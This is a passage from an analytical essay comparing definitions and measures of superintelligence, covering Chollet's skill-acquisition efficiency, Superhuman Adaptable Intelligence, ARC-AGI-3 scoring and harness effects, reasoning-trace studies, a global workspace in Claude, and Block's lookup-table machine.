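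Chollet included these three terms because developers can make a system excellent at one task by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, while it remains useless at everything else. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) restates his measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. If a Spanish speaker and a Korean speaker reach the same level of Portuguese after a year of equal study, the Korean speaker learned more efficiently, because Korean gave her much less of a head start.

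Chollet defined intelligence in general, and he wanted researchers to compare AI with people who start from similar knowledge. His account would define superintelligence only with an added margin, such as learning any human skill from a tenth of the experience a person needs. That margin is impossible on some tasks. For example, any person or machine, however intelligent, needs about 5,000 tries on average to open a lock with an unknown four-digit code. A learner can learn from far less experience than people need only on tasks where people use their experience poorly.

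*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. For instance, a machine that outperformed every expert in every field but could no longer learn would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, at least until the world produced new kinds of work, yet it would score zero on learning.

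### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) defines Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as intelligence that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. The paper measures SAI by how quickly an agent acquires new skills and learns new tasks. It proposes SAI as a research goal to replace AGI, but SAI's requirements are high and broad enough to make it a rival definition of superintelligence too.

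A system that needed a century to overtake people at each task would satisfy the definition but score very badly on the metric. It is also possible to score very well on the metric without satisfying the definition, as a system would if it learned every task in a minute but always stopped just short of the best human.

SAI's metric also differs from Chollet's. The sped-up brain emulation would learn in fewer hours but need just as many examples, so it would be a great advance under SAI's metric but no advance if efficiency means skill gained per example.

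Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible (someone could build the system, at least in theory), internally consistent (a definition presented as general must describe something general) and assessable (there is a clear metric for progress). They reject the Legg-Hutter definition as unfeasible. They also reject the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, because human abilities are not truly general.

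Goldfeder and colleagues list the phrase "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" twice in their table of failed definitions. In one row they credit it to Morris and colleagues and call it inconsistent, and in another they credit it to OpenAI and call it unassessable. The wording is from the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. The two verdicts are compatible, since Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition may fail in several ways.

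The consistency objection is mostly about the word "general". Its proponents fairly reply that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't use the word. It refers to "domains of interest" rather than every possible problem.

SAI is also hard to assess. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the Charter's wording would require testing against an ever-growing set of tasks, but "any task humans can do" is also an ever-growing set. A researcher can measure how fast a system learns one task, but measuring how fast it learns in general requires a sample of tasks and a way to average the results.

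The sample also depends on "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They added the term to exclude endless pointless tasks, mention economic value and societal agreement as possible meanings, and treat the choice between them as largely separate from their argument. But the choice determines what an SAI must be able to learn. For example, no person can predict which of 50 million voters will believe a particular lie. Doing so would have considerable economic value, but most societies would probably not agree that it was useful.

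### The case against general learners

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialised, so human ability is a poor model of generality. Real systems have finite resources, so covering more tasks leaves less for each. They add that the No Free Lunch theorems rule out a learner that is best at every problem. They conclude that researchers should stop pursuing generality and build systems that adapt quickly to tasks that matter.

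Their main evidence that people are specialised is chess. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player ever, loses to ordinary computer programs, which suggests to them that he is good at chess only by human standards. His losses show that human ability in chess has a low ceiling, but generality also concerns how many things a person can learn. Millions of people learn to play chess reasonably well, even though humans didn't evolve to play it.

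LeCun had made the same case on a podcast in December 2025, where he called general intelligence "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can carry out any computation), so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that he was impressed that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all.

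Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this argument to both Hassabis and Elon Musk. Musk's contribution was the sentence "Demis is right", according to Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*. The trading platform Webull reported that LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about words. He conceded that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, but maintained that it is very inefficient at most computational problems. The 2026 paper similarly argues that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

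Neither Hassabis's standard nor the paper's is much use for defining intelligence. Hassabis's is too weak, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The paper's is too strict. For example, a rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts has to cover 1,048,576 combinations. Writing it out as a table takes about a million bits, and almost none of the possible rules can be described much more briefly. People can't learn most of these rules, but no one has a reason to want them.

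The argument from finite resources is stronger when tasks compete. Goldfeder and colleagues say that dividing a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They cite "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another. They also acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. A student who learns arithmetic, for example, can use it in physics, accounting and carpentry. How much a generalist loses therefore has to be measured, and it may differ from one pair of tasks to another.

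The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a learner has seen 1, 1, 1 and has to guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If every four-digit sequence of 0s and 1s is equally likely, then 1, 1, 1, 0 is as likely as 1, 1, 1, 1, so no way of guessing beats a coin toss. The same holds however long the run of ones is, if all sequences of the same length are equally likely.

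The Legg-Hutter score gives simpler environments more weight, which changes the result. A program that prints 1s for ever is very short. One that switches to 0s at some unremarkable point around the millionth digit needs about 20 extra bits to specify where, so its weight is about a million times smaller. Under these weights, guessing another 1 is clearly better than guessing 0, and some learners outperform others overall. The theorems therefore don't show that the Legg-Hutter definition is unfeasible. Its highest-scoring agent is uncomputable, but computable agents still receive scores and can earn reward by learning as they go.

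The theorems give no reason to prefer adaptation over performance either. If all problems were weighted equally, no system would adapt faster than any other. SAI avoids this only because it is restricted to human and useful tasks, and a definition based on performance can have the same restriction. The theorems do imply that any good learner needs assumptions that suit the problems it will face. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point, and Hassabis concedes much the same.

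Their preference for specialists is also hard to reconcile with their metric. They praise AlphaFold for concentrating on one task and write that the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". But AlphaFold would score zero on laundry by that metric. A learning process that could produce a specialist for any important task would meet their target, but it would have to be very broad before it specialised.

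### Two learning curves

Adaptation speed is hard to reduce to one number. For example, System A might score 80% on a new task from the start and never improve, while System B starts at 20%, rises steadily to 95% after ten hours, and stays there.

| Measure | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 80% | 20% | A |
| Score after 8 hours | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| Score after 10 hours | 80% | 95% | B |
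| Average over the first 10 hours | 80% | 57.5% | A |
| Average over the first 25 hours | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| Time to reach 75% | None | 7 h 20 min | A |
| Time to reach 90% | Never | 9 h 20 min | B |

An employer should choose A for an afternoon's work but B for a year's work. Even which of them learns the task faster depends on the score that counts as having learned it.

Prior training can also reverse the ranking. Suppose A had practised similar tasks for 1,000 hours and B had never seen one. After ten hours on the new task, A has earned 80 points from 1,010 hours of experience and B has earned 95 points from ten, so B looks far more efficient. If B had instead practised similar tasks for 3,000 hours, it would have earned about 0.03 points per hour against A's 0.08, and A would look more efficient.

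This division is cruder than Chollet's formula, but the formula needs the same information about what each system learned beforehand. No one can say with confidence which parts of a model's training were relevant to a given task when it was trained on a large part of the internet. It also isn't obvious how to count what people inherit from evolution. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Chollet's standard is hard to meet by adding training data, because it compares data efficiency, but this is true only if the evaluator counts that data.

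### How ARC-AGI-3 scores learning

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks to test learning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest, a set of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing a few keys or, sometimes, clicking on a cell. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words or familiar symbols, so that people and machines start with similar relevant knowledge.

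The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Thinking is free, because only moves that affect the game count. If h is roughly the median number of actions taken by first-time human players who completed a level, and a is the number taken by the AI, then

Level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The formula in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), a study of a visual harness for these games, reports that the official scorer applies the cap after squaring.

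An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on a level. One that takes five times as many scores 4%, and the foundation stops the attempt at that point. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, an AI that finishes only the first three levels, as efficiently as the human baseline, scores 40%. One that finishes all five with twice as many actions scores only 25%, although it has learned the whole game.

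The foundation considered measuring efficiency by time, computation or risk, but chose to count actions because they allow a direct comparison with people. A score based on money would still favour people by a wide margin. The official run of GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting cost about $26,000, or about $475 per game if spread over the 55 games in the semi-private test set, while human testers earned about $13 per game before bonuses.

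The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, but a typical person may not complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The foundation changed the standard soon after release. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule of March 2026, which compared the AI with the second-best of ten players and gave no credit for beating that player. Under that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.37% to 0.25%. In the April version, with the median baseline and the higher cap, Opus 4.6 leads Gemini by 0.50% to 0.40%. These differences are tiny, but they show that the choice of human baseline can change which model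 ranks first.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's Standard harness. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this second harness and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

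That is a large margin over ordinary members of the public who had never seen the games, but not over the best human players, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the work people do. The games also don't measure how much practice a model has had with similar ones. The foundation's paper reports that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colour codes during an earlier ARC test without being given them, which suggests that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training.

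Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 may also partly reflect targeted training. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls such training plausible, though unproven. ARC Prize credits the higher score to better reasoning. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Both explanations could be partly right, but the Witness result suggests that the ARC score overstates how well Opus 5 learns unfamiliar games.

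### The model or the harness

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier discoveries remain available. Switching the same model from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 37 points. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

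The foundation originally reported only scores achieved without a special harness, and it had good evidence for this caution. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game Opus scored 0% with or without it. The harness apparently contained strategies that people had worked out, and those strategies didn't transfer. The foundation also released a program that learns nothing but scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves.

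When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. OpenAI used two settings that retained the reasoning and summarised old messages, neither of which contains a strategy for any game. They raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and rejects software made for the benchmark. He grants that different settings may make comparisons between companies less equal.

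The Provider Adapter result comes from the semi-private games, so it is unlikely to reflect strategies that someone wrote into the harness after studying those games. It is better evidence of learning by a model together with its memory system. It seems reasonable to count memory as part of the learner, since a person can't learn a game without remembering earlier moves. The Standard harness more narrowly measures how well a model learns when it must decide for itself what to write down. That makes it more useful for comparing models, while the Provider Adapter is a better guide to what customers will use.

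Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, so the increase was about eightfold instead of thirteenfold.

Other conditions matter too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates competition entries, which play hidden games offline on one graphics processor within nine hours, from large commercial models, which play the public games with no time limit. Its subtitle attributes ARC-AGI-3 results to perception rather than planning. The foundation's paper concludes the opposite, because the Duke harness let Opus solve games using the same text version of the grid. That shows the format doesn't always prevent success, but it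 could still lower a model's score on many other games. If it does, part of the score measures how well a model reads a picture written as numbers, which people never have to do.

### Skills acquired after a safety test

A fast learner may be able to do more next week than a test shows today. Suppose the task in the two-curve example were breaking into computer networks, and a regulator allowed the release of any system that scored below 50%. B would pass with 20% but cross the limit after four hours of practice. A would fail, although B would eventually become more dangerous.

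B doesn't need to practise if another system has already done so and can pass on what it learned. In a test by the software company Agno, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on ARC-AGI-3 games when it started without help and 96.42 when it received notes from GPT-5.6. This is a vendor's own result on public games, and notes on a puzzle may be easier to pass on than notes on a cyberattack. But the score rose without any retraining, so a safety test of the smaller model alone would have missed most of what it could do with the notes.

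Evaluators could estimate the risk more accurately by giving a system time to practise, the best available memory software and notes from other systems, then measuring how fast it improves. They would still have to guess which tasks people will give it and how much experience it will get. If practice requires laboratory experiments, the delay might give people time to notice a new ability. The delay is much shorter for software tasks, since a system can make thousands of attempts in the time a biologist needs to grow one cell culture.

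## Combining different ways of reasoning in one system

A system could learn every human skill quickly and still use those skills one at a time. Some accounts of intelligence therefore cover integration, which means using several ways of reasoning together on one problem so that each constrains the others. Four common ways of reasoning are formal (what follows from rules or numbers), causal (what would happen if something changed), spatial (where things are and how they move) and social (what other people know, want and will do).

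Evacuating a town before a flood requires all four kinds of reasoning. The planner has to work out how many bus trips the town needs, when the water will cut each road, which routes to use and how residents will behave. Suppose many parents will drive to the school first to collect their children. Their cars will jam the shortest route and delay the buses, so some buses will reach a low bridge after it floods. A planner could answer each of the four questions correctly on its own and still send buses into the flood, unless they combine the answers and use what they know about the parents to change the route and timetable.

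Integration requires more than having many skills. The ten-domain score of Hendrycks and colleagues would give full marks to a system that passed the tests for each ability, even if it could not combine those abilities in other work. Integration also differs from multimodal input, which means taking in images or sound as well as text. A model can describe a flood map accurately and then ignore it when writing the timetable, and a blind engineer can combine spatial and causal reasoning without any visual input.

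Integration of reasoning describes how a system solves problems and doesn't show whether it feels anything. The similar phrase "integrated information" comes from a theory of consciousness that neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. Integrated information is a measure of how much the state of a whole system determines about its own past and future, beyond what its separate parts determine. Any network whose signals only travel forwards scores zero, however well it solves problems, while some simple circuits that solve no problems score above zero.

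### Ten specialists and a switchboard

A single system that has ten skills, each far beyond any person's, and uses them together differs from ten programs that each have one of those skills, with a switchboard that sends every question to the right program.

Suppose a task has four parts, each system does each part correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the integrated system succeeds in 0.95⁴ of cases, or 81%. The switchboard also has to pass the work between specialists three times. If each hand-off has an 80% chance of keeping the context the next specialist needs, its success rate falls to 0.81 × 0.8³, or 42%. Both systems would still score 95% on each part if the parts were tested separately.

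These numbers are only an illustration, and better hand-offs would close most of the gap. The switchboard would succeed 70% of the time if each hand-off kept the context in 95% of cases, and 79% if each kept it in 99%. With perfect hand-offs, it would match the integrated system at 81%. The switchboard does worse only because it loses context, so the example doesn't show that one large network is better than ten small ones.

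To be integrated, a system must revise its plan as well as keep all the context. In the flood example, the route specialist might finish before the social specialist discovers what the parents will do. Complete notes don't help unless someone sends the plan back for revision. A switchboard that circulated the plan until all the specialists accepted it would meet the definition of integration, even though it consisted of ten programs. If the specialists also caught and corrected half of one another's mistakes, each part would be right 97.5% of the time and the whole task 90% of the time, up from 81%. Building specialists, the research aim that Goldfeder and colleagues defend, is therefore compatible with integration, but much of its success would depend on how the specialists communicate.

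### Conversations inside reasoning models

Reasoning traces, the working that models write out before they answer, give some evidence about how current models combine ideas. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these traces resemble a conversation between people with different views, and that this partly explains why the models reason well. They propose a mechanism and don't define superintelligence, but James Evans, who co-wrote the paper, has since helped to develop a wider thesis about groups based on the result.

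Kim and colleagues collected traces for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not to reason at length. The main comparisons pair each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model developed from the same base model, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-IT.

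A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the traces and counted four conversational behaviours:

- question-answering, in which the trace asks something and then answers it
- perspective shift, a move to a different idea, assumption or approach
- conflict of perspectives, such as "Wait, that can't be right"
- reconciliation, in which conflicting views come together in one coherent answer

| Behaviour | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen | Judge's agreement with a human |
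|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +34.5 points | +45.9 points | 0.63 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 points | +37.8 points | 0.74 |
| Conflict of perspectives | No figure in the main text | +29.3 points | 0.86 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 points | +34.4 points | 0.66 |

The differences are in percentage points and compare the share of traces that showed the behaviour more than once. In the last column, 1 means perfect agreement. A long trace has more room for every behaviour, so Kim and colleagues compared models on the same problem and adjusted for the logarithm of trace length. The reasoning models still showed far more of these behaviours. The adjustment assumes that length affects every model's behaviour in the same way, which may not be exactly true.

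On one chemistry problem, R1's reasoning broke off with an objection that a molecule was cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene. V3's reasoning contained no objections to its own steps, and its answer was wrong. R1 generally showed more conversational behaviour on harder problems. The judge also found more varied personalities and kinds of expertise in the reasoning models' traces than in those of the instruction-tuned models. The apparent speakers in the reasoning models' traces differed especially in agreeableness and anxiety, but they were more uniformly conscientious.

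To test cause and effect, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, while it was running. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns called features, and chose a feature that activates on words such as "Oh!" used to express surprise or realisation. About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational.

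The model then attempted 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature at every step raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it by the same amount lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also increased all four conversational behaviours and added nearly six checks of a result against the target per trace.

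Two further experiments used models with 3 billion parameters. In the first, Qwen-2.5-3B learned Countdown by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Correct answers made up 90% of the reward and correct layout 10%, and conversation was not rewarded. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% over 250 training steps, while question-answering and conflicts of perspective became more common.

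In the second experiment, copies of the model trained on about 500 correct solutions before reinforcement learning. One copy trained on dialogues between characters with different personalities, and another on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps, the dialogue-trained copy reached about 38% accuracy and the other 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B the gap was wider, with accuracies of 40% and 18% by step 150. Training on Countdown dialogues also helped a model improve faster during later training on a very different task, detecting false political headlines.

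### One voice or several

These experiments give good evidence that something about conversational reasoning helps small models solve arithmetic puzzles, but much less evidence that the models integrate different ways of reasoning. Countdown needs little besides arithmetic and trial and error, so it can't show whether a model combines causal, spatial and social reasoning. Reconciliation, the behaviour closest to integration, hardly increased in the first reinforcement-learning experiment. Kim and colleagues take this to suggest that the different approaches competed and did not work together effectively.

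The traces also may not contain different perspectives at all. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, but a person who notices a slip in her own arithmetic says the same thing. Kim and colleagues tested their judge on transcripts of 1,196 real debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the correct person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This shows that the judge can often tell speakers apart when a text has several, but not that a model's trace has more than one. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the traces are conversations among simulated people or one mind's imitation of such conversations.

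The steering result may have a simpler explanation. A model that writes "Oh!" more often may make another attempt each time, and extra attempts help in Countdown. When Kim and colleagues compared how different features affected accuracy, they controlled for the problem but not for answer length. Randomly chosen conversational features beat random non-conversational ones by only about 4 percentage points, so most of the 28-point gain seems to depend on this particular feature rather than on conversation in general.

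The dialogues and single-voice solutions also differed in more than the number of voices. In the published examples, the characters make a false start, notice that they have missed the target and recalculate, while the single voice goes straight to the answer. A fairer control would include the same mistakes and corrections in one voice. Qwen-2.5-3B also eventually performed as well without being trained on dialogues, although it began to use conversational behaviours of its own along the way. At least for that model, the dialogues sped up learning but didn't improve its final performance.

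Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, tested a related idea with different experiments. They looked inside four models for activity associated with eight roles, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier. The eight patterns overlapped so much that they amounted to about two to four independent ones. Tracking the roles helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but tracking random directions in the model's activity worked about as well. Strengthening or weakening roles at chosen points raised three models' scores by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points and lowered Phi-4-reasoning's from 53.0% to 38.5%. Herrmann and colleagues say their measurements do not imply separate agents or voices.

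Features that seem to represent reasoning can instead respond to particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested candidate features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active when a few associated words appeared in text that contained no reasoning. For the rest, they could write other text without reasoning that activated the feature, or reword real reasoning so that it no longer did. They did not test the "Oh!" feature, which its discoverers describe as responding to a kind of word, but their results make it risky to conclude from such a feature that a model holds an internal debate.

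### A shared workspace in Claude

A model could also combine information without writing it in a trace. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in Anthropic's Claude models. They drew on global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processes that work mostly in isolation but share a small workspace, whose contents are available to all of them. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits much of the inspiration to a version of the theory by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux.

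Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens. For each word in a language model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word later. They call the part of the model's activity made up of these patterns the J-space. About 25 patterns are usually active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

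The contents of the J-space affect the model's answers. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" before the answer appears. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the answer became "6". On 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step changed the answer as predicted in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

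Another experiment tested whether different operations use the same representation. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude about France's capital, language, continent and currency, making the same internal swap from France to China each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or in a form that the lens can't read.

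Removing the most active J-space patterns reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. It also brought translation, analogies and summaries well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. The model still answered multiple-choice questions, judged the mood of a text and found facts in a passage almost as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps held information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

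A shared workspace could reduce the switchboard's problem of lost context, since any part of the model can read what another part has written there. But integration also requires the parts to constrain one another. In the France experiment, four separate answers depend on one country, but none of them affects the others. The lens also lists ideas without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether or not the model had connected them correctly. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude contains separate specialist modules like those the theory describes in the brain.

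Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces a small example with a publicly available model. It concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Definitions that look inside the system

A definition of superintelligence could refer to a system's inner workings instead of its performance on tasks. *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (Chae, 2026) explicitly defines it this way, as a "dynamical stability class".

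The idea concerns how a system responds to a small disturbance. A mode is one independent pattern of disturbance, and its relaxation rate λ is how quickly it dies away. A mode with a rate of 1 shrinks to 37% of its size in one unit of time, and a mode with a rate of 0.01 takes 100 units. If ρ(λ) describes how a system's modes are distributed over these rates, the share slower than a threshold λc is

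W(λc) = ∫ ρ(λ) dλ, from 0 to λc

Chae counts a cognitive system that follows his equations as superintelligent if its share of slow modes does not shrink towards zero as the system grows, while its overall activity stays tightly controlled. For example, a system with 200 slow modes out of 1,000 would qualify if it had 200,000 after growing to a million modes, but not if it still had only 200. Slow modes let distant parts of a system influence one another for a long time, and the control keeps that influence from growing so much that the system breaks down. "Near-critical" means close to the boundary between settling down and running out of control.

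A system can meet the criterion without being intelligent. One example is a large set of frictionless pendulums with a governor that keeps their total energy constant. A disturbance to one pendulum's timing never dies away, but the governor quickly corrects any change in the total energy. If it does so at a rate of 1 and the threshold is 0.01, at most 100 modes can be faster than the threshold. In a set with a million modes, at least 99.99% are therefore slow, and this share rises as the set grows. The pendulums satisfy the spectral condition but solve no problems. The word "cognitive" might exclude them, but then that word, rather than the criterion, would be separating intelligent systems from the rest. Chae supports the theory with simulations of his own equations, which can show that such a regime exists but not that a system in it would outperform anyone.

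Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, propose a capacity closer to integration as defined here. Situation perception is the ability to build internal simulations of possible worlds, revise them and act on them. It needs prediction, a compressed long-term memory and active learning guided by goals. The system remembers what it has seen, infers the present situation, simulates the outcome of each possible action, acts, and corrects its model if the actual outcome differs from the prediction. Yuan and Chua present this capacity as necessary for superintelligence, not as a full definition of it.

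They list five criteria for a system: keeping track of hidden objects, predicting the effects of its own actions, comparing possible futures before acting, remembering lessons without storing every detail, and learning from failed predictions. Predicting the effects of its actions requires a system to distinguish observing from intervening. A barometer reading falls before a storm, but forcing the needle down doesn't bring rain, and a system that had learned only the correlation might predict that it would.

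Yuan and Chua suggest three tests but report no experiments. A system would have to predict where a dropped object will go (the apple test), discover the rules of an unfamiliar game (the game test), and predict where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away (the false-belief test). They argue that current language models lack situation perception. But the game test resembles ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline when its harness preserved its memory. That result makes their claim harder to defend, at least for small worlds with fixed rules.

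### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently without any intelligent processing. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds one that starts with all three lines, and it repeats this until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that the machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence its answers show belongs to its programmers.

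Nobody could build Block's machine. If a person could choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, its lookup table would need at least 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable. If it is, then a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent.

The machine passes all three of Yuan and Chua's tests when they are conducted as conversation. It outputs that the apple falls and that the person will look in the object's old place because a programmer wrote those lines. It also seems to learn the rules of a game described in words, since its later lines fit everything said earlier. But it simulates nothing, so by definition it lacks situation perception. Passing these behavioural tests therefore can't confirm that a system has the inner capacity they are meant to detect.

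Chae's criterion would exclude Block's machine more directly, because it concerns a machine's dynamics rather than its output. But it would also admit systems even less useful than that machine, such as the pendulums. Examining a machine's internals can help to rule out Block's machine only if the property examined is related to solving problems.

### If integration helps, performance already counts it

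Defining superintelligence by integration is difficult to justify. Bostrom's definition already counts any improvement integration makes to a system's performance at work people care about, and it is hard to see why integration should count as intelligence if it makes no difference to what the system can do.

One reply is that researchers usually measure performance one domain at a time, so their tests miss the work that needs integration. This is true of the switchboard, whose parts all score 95%. But the definition can stay the same if the tests improve, because evacuating a town is also a domain of interest, and a system that does it badly falls short in that domain.

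A better reply is that integration predicts performance on untested problems, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on a system or restrict it most needs to know. No test can cover everything. Ten skills can combine in 1,013 ways, counting every group of two or more, and each combination includes countless problems. Suppose two systems pass the same 200 tests, one by using stored solutions and the other by reasoning from a shared model of the situation. The second is much more likely to succeed on a new combination.

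This makes integration evidence of superintelligence, but not part of its definition. Block's complete table would do as well on an untested conversation as on a tested one, because it already contains every conversation. The prediction can also fail. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China, that one change made four answers wrong at once. Four separate specialists might have disagreed, which would have revealed the mistake.

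Integration may also be unavoidable in any superintelligence that people could build, because a system that worked out answers from shared knowledge would need vastly less storage than the lookup table. Researchers should then care about integration as a cause of good performance, but a definition based on performance would not need to change to account for it.

Block accepts that two systems can behave identically while only one is intelligent, because intelligence depends on how the behaviour arises. This view is consistent, and it makes integration part of the definition. But a lookup table that could outwit every government would be as dangerous as a thinking machine that could. For judging a system's effects on the world, it seems better to define superintelligence by performance and to treat integration as a clue to how the system would perform on tasks nobody has tested yet.

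### Measuring integration and overseeing it

A simple measure of integration would divide a system's success on a joint task by the success its separate scores predict. In the four-part example, the integrated system gets 81/81, or 1, and the switchboard gets 42/81, or about 0.5. A system whose parts corrected one another could score above 1.

The calculation assumes that mistakes in different parts are independent. If all four specialists failed on the same difficult 5% of cases, they would succeed together 95% of the time without correcting any mistakes, and the ratio would wrongly suggest integration. Evaluators could reduce this problem by running the same system on the same tasks with and without the information its parts normally share.

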